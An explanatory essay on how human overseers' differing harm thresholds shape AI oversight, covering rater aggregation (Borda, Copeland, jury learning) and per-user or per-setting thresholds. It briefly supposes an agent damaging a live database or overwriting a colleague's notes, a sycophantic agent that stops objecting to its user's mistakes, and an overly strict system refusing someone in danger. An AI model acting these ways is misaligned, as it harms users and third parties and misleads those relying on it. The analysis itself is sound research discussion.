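Experience seems to affect judgements of harm. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI system. Those who had experienced more toxic behaviour online gave higher ratings. But traits such as age, education, values and online experience explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. Most of the variation came from the requests, so traits could not have explained a large share.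 Even so, a developer who wants to know someone's standard should ask that person instead of inferring it from their group.

The main problem with deferring to a strict minority is that a low threshold doesn't prove greater harm. People can also gain influence by objecting more than they need to. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that when people differ in ways the data don't record, no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons, however many it has. The developer needs direct evidence of who is harmed and how badly, such as interviews or incident reports.

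### A team that tightens up after an accident

Suppose an agent damages a live database, and its supervisors then start blocking database changes they used to allow. An analyst who treats this as drift will adjust the new decisions back to the old threshold, which removes whatever the supervisors learned from the accident.

How much the team should have learned depends on what it knew before. Suppose it believed that such changes go wrong 1% of the time. If that belief carried as much weight as about 100 observations, one accident raises the estimate to 2 in 101, or about 2%. If it carried the weight of only 10, the estimate rises to 1.1 in 11, or 10%. A team that stops anything with more than a 5% chance of serious damage should change its behaviour only in the second case.

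When a team comes to think database changes are more dangerous, b in the threshold formula, the badness of those changes, rises while t stays the same. An analyst who keeps b at its old value will wrongly attribute the extra stops to greater strictness.

An accident can also make people stricter about unrelated things. The weaker bail judges, for example, released fewer defendants after hearing about an unrelated defendant's arrest. If the team now also stops harmless edits to text files, that part of the change is probably an overreaction. Comparing the team's decisions on the same set of recordings before and after the accident would show how widely the strictness has spread.

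If the change is justified, the old record needs updating. A developer can do this by recalculating how often the team would have stopped past actions under its new view of the risk. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that developers need to keep reassessing whose perspectives they prioritise, because judgements of safety change over time.

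### The average is also a choice

Estimating thresholds can show how much stricter Ana is than Cara, but not which threshold an agent should obey, so two developers could agree on every estimate and still choose different target thresholds.

The developer adjusted Ana and Cara's log to a threshold of 0, which is also Ben's threshold. Averaging the three thresholds would have given 0.33, but that average isn't a neutral choice because the developer can change it by hiring overseers with different thresholds.

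| Overseers | Average threshold | Y stopped | X stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Cara | 0.33 | 42% | 66% |
| The same three and another person like Ana | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| The same three and another person like Cara | 0.75 | 32% | 56% |

The median also changes with the staff. It is 0 for the original three overseers, −0.5 with a second overseer like Ana, and 1 with a second like Cara. Analysts who set zero at the average overseer can miss this shift, because the target is still called 0 after the staff changes.

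Ali and colleagues found that both the choice of raters and the method of combining their ratings affect a trained model. They collected ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic text than models trained on men's.

The method of handling disagreement made a larger difference. Keeping every rating reduced the models' toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.229 for averaging, 0.158 for majority voting and 0.039 for keeping only unanimous cases. Some of this is probably due to the amount of data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only 1,761 different answers, and raters disagreed about most of those answers. Averaging and majority voting both reduce each answer to one label, so the gap between them is better evidence that the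 method itself matters. Another AI model scored toxicity, so the ranking of the methods also depends on that model's standard.

### Which voting rule the training applies

Siththaranjan and colleagues support the same point for comparisons by proving that ordinary preference learning ranks answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average success against the alternatives. Their proof covers choices between pairs of answers, so it doesn't directly apply to records of stopped and allowed actions.

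Pooling comparisons is sometimes harmless. If the amounts by which people's benefits differ from the average follow the same distribution for every answer and are independent between answers, Borda count normally ranks the answers in the same order as average benefit. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition because one answer matters enormously to a minority and the other does not.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics behind the result to much earlier work on rankings. It also explains that Borda count favours answers most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. This can prevent a narrow majority from imposing something many people dislike, but it can also favour bland answers.

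A small change in data preparation can change which voting rule training follows. Many developers first keep only the majority's choice from each pair of answers. Halpern and colleagues explain that training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head votes they win. In the earlier example with answers A, B and C, Borda count put B first although 60% of raters preferred A. The Copeland rule puts A first because A wins both of its head-to-head votes.

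Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, offer a partial defence of Borda count. They assume that people choose more consistently when they care more about the difference, so the share of votes contains some information about strength of feeling. Under their assumptions, the best possible average benefit is at most

[(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))]²

times the average benefit of the Borda winner, where β measures how closely choices follow benefits. This is about 1.2 when β is 1 and 6.4 when β is 5. The guarantee is therefore strong when people's choices are noisy and weak when they are nearly consistent.

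A model can also estimate how much raters disagree without deciding which of them are right. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to predict a range of scores for each answer, using data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested it on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Ranking answers by the average of the range put the harmful answer higher 32% of the time. Ranking them by a value near the bottom of the range, which gives more weight to the least favourable judgements, reduced this to 13%. The model's estimates were the same both times, and its accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66% either way.

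### Choosing a jury

Jury learning requires developers to state whose judgments count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new online comment. A developer specifies a jury, such as six women and six men, and the software draws people from the dataset who fit. It averages their predicted ratings, repeats this with many juries drawn to the same specification, and reports the median result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

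Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for detecting toxic comments. The juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset would have supplied by default. Using these juries changed 14% of the verdicts. The default choice of raters therefore affected the verdicts, but the experiment can't show that the new ones were better.

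A later model, described in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), matched or outperformed jury learning on every dataset tested and was clearly more accurate on safety ratings. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which grouping people by a single trait, such as age, did not improve predictions, but finds that combinations of traits do help. Reserving a jury seat for a woman may therefore do little to change the standard the jury applies. For oversight, it may be better to reserve seats for people with relevant experience, such as nurses, or for people whose thresholds the developer has measured.

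Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of under-represented groups to a model of the majority's judgements. These rules can only make an answer more likely to count as unsafe, so any group could have an answer flagged. This protects minorities that bear a harm, but it also gives the strictest group on each subject a veto.

However a jury is designed, someone still has to choose its members. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems generally can't align equally with everyone's preferences. It also describes critics who think technical methods for balancing preferences can distract from the question of who holds power.

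### One threshold, one per setting or one per user

The remaining premise is that one standard should apply to everyone. This is most convincing for evaluation. If a developer wants to know whether a new agent is better than an old one, overseers must apply the same threshold to both, and the level of that threshold matters less. The level is crucial when deciding what an agent may do.

*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) defends a common minimum standard of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Above that minimum, it would let systems adapt to different conventions and legitimate trade-offs between values. This is a good reply to the worry that respecting different standards means accepting any standard. But people can still disagree about where the minimum lies, as the psychiatrists did about how explicitly a chatbot must admit that it isn't a professional.

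A threshold for each setting suits the nurse and the hobbyist better. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system should meet the standards of its social role, so that a tutor follows the ethics of teaching and a mediator is impartial. The medical assistant could then use a 5% limit on a hospital ward and a 20% limit in a simulation. But the developer has to identify the setting correctly, because the 20% limit is no longer appropriate if the hobbyist starts asking about a sick relative.

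Setting a threshold for each user can match individual views more closely. In the study by Li and colleagues, GPT-4.1 predicted people's harm ratings with an average error of about 20 points out of 100 when given examples of that person's ratings, compared with about 25 points when given examples of the group's average ratings. However, it was given 100 ratings from each person. Interventions are rarer and less informative than ratings, so estimating one user's threshold could take several hundred decisions.

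Users may also want a system to agree with them when it shouldn't. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that when people disagree about values, a system should not simply repeat the user's view. An agent that learns its limits entirely from one user could become least likely to object when that user is making a mistake.

The strongest reason to limit personal thresholds is that an agent's actions can affect other people. If Cara doesn't mind her own sentences being reworded, the agent can reasonably follow her preference. But when it overwrites a colleague's notes, the colleague is the one affected, so Cara's tolerance shouldn't determine whether the edit is acceptable.

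A developer can combine these approaches by letting users choose their own thresholds up to a common limit. With a limit of 1, Ana would keep her threshold of −1, but Cara's would fall from 2 to 1. The chance that Cara stops the agent for action X would rise from 27% to 50%. The developer would need to ban outright any action that no user should be able to permit, because even a low threshold lets some instances through.

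Such a limit protects people only from too much leniency. In mental health support, a system that is too strict may refuse to help someone in danger, or reply so coldly that the person leaves. Where stopping can also do serious harm, the developer has to limit both how lenient and how strict users can make the system.
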